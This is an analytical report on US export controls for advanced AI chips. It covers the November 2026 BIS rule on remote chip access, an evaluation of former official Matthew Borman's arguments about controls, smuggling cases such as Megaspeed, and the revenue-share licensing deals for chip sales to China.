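He does not appear to have publicly endorsed or criticised the rule since leaving. His closest comment is a general remark in an August 2025 CSIS essay that controls must adapt to AI diffusion. Two months earlier, he said BIS could use more information about controlled goods leaving third countries and should calibrate new controls carefully, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025). Those two views are consistent with either supporting or opposing the quotas.

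### What the November 2026 rule kept and replaced

BIS rescinded the diffusion rule in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the interim rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. BIS's influence had long rested on its skill in drafting, but according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the interim rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

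The most important new control concerns renting chips. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a foreign data centre to rent chips that it could not legally buy.

The new rule restricts such arrangements by regulating the chips themselves. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. That equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what the diffusion rule let a company receive under its small-order exception. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the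 work across them. The operator also needs a licence if it starts providing these companies with more than the limit after the chips have arrived.

BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster thought some of the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements were open to challenge.

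For physical shipments, BIS dropped the worldwide licence requirement and returned to the country groups it had covered before, adding Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. Buyers in these five countries do not need a licence if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter export controls.

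| Part of the January 2025 rules | After November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement and country quotas | Rescinded; BIS requires licences for selected countries |
| Control on closed model weights | Rescinded |
| Licence exception for making and storing advanced chips | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept |
| Presumption that chips at 16/14 nanometres or below are controlled | Kept, with fewer ways for some designers to overcome it |

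The change to the foundry presumption affects chip designers if they or their ultimate parents are located in the five added countries or the groups already subject to licensing. Foundries and packagers can no longer clear these designers' chips by counting transistors, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in the South Korean trade paper ETNews. The article explains that Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split a design into chips below the transistor limit and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Korean foundries and packagers could also lose legitimate business, because the transistor count had mainly been used by smaller designers without BIS approval.

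The foundry could have cleared the imagined Singapore start-up's single 18-billion-transistor die in 2025, but the die would now remain a presumed AI chip however few transistors it had. Unless BIS approved the start-up as a designer, the foundry would need a licence to send it the chips.

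## Borman's public case for chip controls, and how it holds up

Borman set out his case for chip controls in the summer of 2025, a few months after leaving BIS. In June, Navin Girishankar, who runs the economic security and technology department at the think tank CSIS, interviewed him for the CSIS podcast episode *Export Controls to Secure U.S. Innovation featuring Matthew Borman* (2025). In July, Borman contributed a list of questions about the administration's AI Action Plan to *Experts React* (Girishankar, 2025). In August, he and Girishankar answered the economist Marco Macchiavelli in an essay for a CSIS debate, *Back & Forth 5* (2025).

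The interview and the essay differ in tone. In the interview, Borman saw "validity to both perspectives" on whether controls help or harm American companies, according to Export Compliance Daily. He said it was "relatively easy to put controls in place" but much harder to anticipate the consequences, including retaliation. In the essay, he and Girishankar complained that most critics underplay the threat from China. The interview is the better guide to his own views because he co-wrote the essay. In both, he described export controls as one tool in a broader plan.

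Borman told Girishankar that the goal of the chip controls "seems to be" to keep China from being able to train large language models. He wondered whether other uses of AI also threatened national security. If they did, BIS would have to control more chips, and companies would need enough customers outside China to make up for the lost sales.

### Lost sales

Macchiavelli's main objection was that controls hurt the companies whose technology the government wants to protect. He cited a paper he co-wrote, *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), which studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. The paper examined whether these suppliers found new customers and what happened to their market value and finances.

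The suppliers stopped selling to the restricted customers, as the government intended. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. But they struggled to find replacements in the United States or in friendly countries. Their profitability and employment fell, and they lost $130 billion in market value. The average loss was $857 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, which implies about 150 affected suppliers:

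$130 billion ÷ $857 million ≈ 152

These are large losses, but a fall in market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so $130 billion is not an annual cost. The study also covered restrictions on selected Chinese firms, whereas the October 2022 rule restricted chip sales to the whole country. The study did not measure any benefit to national security.

Borman and Girishankar conceded that controls cost companies sales, but argued that what matters is how American companies fare against foreign competitors. If a competitor takes over the sale, China still gets the technology and may later sell its own products around the world in place of American ones. They considered that outcome far worse than the immediate loss of revenue. The standard is reasonable, but they gave no figures on how often foreign companies had taken over the lost sales.

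The answer to Borman's question about other markets probably depends on the product. Alan Estevez, the former head of BIS, argued in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that chip companies could sell to data centres elsewhere. "It's a big world out there," he said. Makers of chipmaking equipment have fewer alternatives, because most chips are made in a handful of Asian countries. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that the 2022 controls "will cripple" American equipment makers.

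### Smuggling and the test of Chinese factories

Macchiavelli also pointed out that Chinese buyers can evade the controls by setting up front companies. Borman and Girishankar replied that controls can work without stopping every shipment, as long as they raise costs and cause delays. As evidence, they said Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled advanced chips and moving them through third countries.

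A price that high suggests that the chips are scarce in China. A developer with a fixed budget could buy only half as many. But the price is weak evidence of how many chips get through, and it gives smugglers a strong incentive to bring in more.

Prosecutors have since described some of the methods. Members of one network bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries, removed their labels and rebranded the chips under the name of a fictional company, "SANDKYAN", according to a commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). The Justice Department later charged three more people, whom it accused of ordering about 750 servers.

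The biggest controversy concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are illegal to ship to China without US permission, had reached a Chinese data centre with ties to Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's reinstated chief executive, had previously denied that the company's chips were being diverted to China. After House members questioned him for 11 hours on 1 December 2026, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang now agreed that some chips had been diverted, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. There were no public charges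 as of that day, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

In the June 2025 interview, Borman acknowledged that China had got "some things that they shouldn't have". He said the good news was that "those weren't produced by Chinese fabs" (chip factories). He took this as a sign that the controls had so far kept Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips.

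That reasoning is close to circular, because chips that reach China in breach of US controls come from abroad almost by definition. Their origin is not direct evidence of what Chinese factories can make. The price of smuggled chips supports the same conclusion better, since Chinese companies would hardly pay double if they could buy enough equally good chips at home.

Even then, the test leaves out much of the computing power available to Chinese developers. They can train a model just as well on smuggled Nvidia chips, or on chips rented abroad, as on Chinese-made ones. If smuggling doubled, the controls would still pass Borman's test. Yet if the aim is to limit China's ability to train large models, total computing power matters more than where the chips came from.

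### Self-sufficiency and the time that controls buy

Macchiavelli suspected that the controls were pushing China to develop its own technology faster. He acknowledged that there was little systematic evidence of this, but gave two examples. Huawei had almost collapsed after the first controls in 2019, then surprised the markets in 2023 with a phone containing advanced chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had produced competitive models at a fraction of the usual computing cost.

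Borman and Girishankar called the concern "valid" but said China was already pursuing self-sufficiency before the current controls. They cited Made in China 2025 and the 14th Five-Year Plan. Made in China 2025 is the stronger example because it dates from 2015. The five-year plan began in 2021, two years after the restrictions on Huawei, so it could partly have been a response to them.

Pressure can also speed up an existing policy. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes a study that found controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". This supports Macchiavelli, though the study ended before the chip controls began and does not show that the Chinese companies caught up with foreign rivals.

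Borman and Girishankar thought the right question was whether China would have advanced faster without the controls. They believed it would have, and that the controls had therefore given the United States time. They added that this time would be valuable only if the country used it to invest and innovate.

Evidence from 2026 gives their claim some support. In January, Estevez, defending a policy he had helped make, said that China was "a couple of generations" behind the cutting edge of chipmaking and credited the controls on equipment. But in June, *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) think tank, reported that Chinese companies were starting to make near-frontier chips with older lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. China has several hundred of these deep ultraviolet machines. AEI thought they would almost certainly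 be able to print millions of high-end logic dies that year, which Huawei would package into AI processors.

The two accounts are compatible, because China could be unable to make the best chips and still make large numbers of slightly weaker ones. Borman claimed only that the controls had kept Chinese factories from making "the most advanced chips", and this still looks right. But his claim is less reassuring given AEI's forecast, because a developer can partly compensate for weaker chips by using more of them.

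David Feith, a former National Security Council official, was more confident about the controls that same month. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), he said China's best AI chips were much less capable than American ones and were falling further behind, in significant part because of US and allied export controls. He also said the United States and its allies had a substantial advantage in computing power.

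The controls account for some, but not all, of that advantage. Without them, Chinese companies could have bought many more Nvidia chips, so the gap would almost certainly have been smaller at first. But some of the gap now exists because Beijing has put up its own barriers to Nvidia's chips to favour domestic suppliers.

### Why allies have to join

Borman told industry in 2019 that a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing from another country. The American company also loses revenue that it could have spent on research. In the 2025 interview, he again warned against controls that leave adversaries "simply buying from a foreign firm", in Export Compliance Daily's paraphrase.

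Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers use to produce the most advanced semiconductors, so Washington needed the Dutch government's help to keep them out of China. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, credited the first Trump administration with pioneering this approach. After the October 2022 rule, Japan also restricted exports of some other advanced equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so that September. AEI's findings suggest that these controls still left China with too many useful older machines, and AEI called for allies to restrict purchases and upgrades.

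Borman had experience with this kind of diplomacy. Akin credits him with quickly assembling a coalition of 38 countries that coordinated controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. He also co-chaired working groups on export controls with the European Commission, Japan and South Korea. CSIS says he played a central role in strengthening controls with "key technology suppliers", but does not credit him specifically with the Dutch or Japanese equipment controls.

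Borman and Girishankar used Russia as an example of what coordinated controls can do. They argued that the controls had made it harder for Russia to produce precision missiles by raising costs and forcing it to use inferior parts. They acknowledged that Russia could still get chips from China and elsewhere, which illustrates Borman's warning about alternative suppliers. The coalition behind the Russia controls may also be hard to repeat. Russia had just invaded a neighbour, whereas controls on China require allies to give up a major market over a more distant threat.

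In July 2025 Borman asked whether talks with allies on aligning their controls had "resumed", which implies he thought they had stopped. He also asked whether Commerce had identified the foreign components that Chinese equipment makers depend on, and whether it could restrict them through tariffs or by applying US rules abroad. These components matter because China may still be able to import the parts to build machines it can no longer buy finished.

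### What BIS knows and what it does about it

Borman told Girishankar that companies use only about half of the export licences that BIS approves. If that was true in the 2023 fiscal year, when BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85 percent of them, the calculation would be:

38,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 16,000 licences used

The number of approvals is therefore much higher than the number of licensed sales that take place. Borman said BIS gained real expertise on what was actually leaving the United States under its licences only in President George W. Bush's second term, and he called this "a huge inflection point".

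Borman thought BIS would next need to know what was leaving other countries and where it was going. Suppose a Taiwanese factory ships AI chips to a data-centre company in Singapore, which sends them on to Malaysia and then to China. Because the chips never leave an American port, US export records would not include any of these shipments. Borman said BIS needed more of this data, and better tools and enough people to analyse it. He admitted that recruitment was difficult because industry pays more. BIS tried to attract people with its mission and the chance to take on responsibility early.

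Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The AI Action Plan also called for location verification. In his July 2025 questions, Borman asked whether the technology existed to do this without harming the chips' performance and security, and whether Commerce had the resources for closer monitoring.

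The Megaspeed case suggests better information would not be enough. Commerce investigators began examining the company in 2024, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but the government did not blacklist the company until November 2026. Nvidia says Megaspeed was never the subject of an "is informed" letter, the fast tool that Borman recommended to the Europeans in 2019. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of every such letter since January 2025.

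If Nvidia's account is correct, BIS had suspicions for well over a year and did not use one of its quickest powers. Investigators may have had good reasons to wait, such as to avoid alerting a suspect. Former officials gave a different explanation in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). They described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

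Borman's concern about staffing has held up better. Dozens of career officials, including senior engineers and EAR experts, left BIS and other enforcement agencies in early 2025. According to Timura and Toussaint, by January 2026 licence applications were taking longer than at any time in more than 30 years, and BIS was adding far fewer names to the Entity List. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, blamed much of the bureau's dysfunction on the leadership's "baseless distrust and marginalization of career staff" in *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). The new leadership also insisted on reviewing nearly every licence, which may also have contributed to the delays, so more staff might not have prevented them.

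### Controls as bargaining chips

Borman was cautious when Girishankar asked him about including export controls in trade talks. He said governments had historically kept the two apart because "national security is not a trade issue". He warned that another country might lack the legal authority or political will to impose the controls Washington wanted, and that negotiated controls could "come out to be less than they started with".

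By August he and Girishankar were criticising the administration more openly. They objected that it had eased chip restrictions in response to China easing its limits on rare earths, and that it was reportedly granting licences in return for a share of export revenue. They worried that such deals made controls look "transactional rather than principled".

The chip at issue was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. The administration began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, then changed course in July. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue (CNAS, *Export Controls*, 2025). This raised a legal question, because ECRA, which Borman helped draft, forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application, and a share of the resulting sales looks much like such a fee. Borman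 and Girishankar did not make that argument.

The next deal went further. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, so its TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It would now review license applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming denial, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Exporters also had to meet strict certification requirements, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains.

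The administration had commercial and strategic reasons for allowing chip sales to China. Trump said the H200 sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Lutnick had defended the H20 sales on CNBC in July 2025 by arguing that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology. Kharon reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on AI technology that was not American. Macchiavelli had also argued that cutting China off reduces American leverage. Estevez, by contrast, thought that selling American technology to China would only give it a foundation to build its own on.

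Sales to China have not gone as the administration hoped. Nvidia has told investors that it forecasts no revenue from data-centre chips in China, because of both Beijing's resistance and US licensing requirements. China is unlikely to become dependent on American chips while it is turning them down. Beijing's resistance also fits Borman's view that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did, although years of US restrictions gave China another reason not to rely on American suppliers.

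Borman's warning about trade talks looked sound for most of 2026. BIS had already suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies after talks with China, and in January Estevez predicted that the Trump–Xi deal would prevent significant changes to US export controls that year. The November rule on remote access to chips proved Estevez wrong, but it came only after the Megaspeed scandal had made the existing policy hard to defend.
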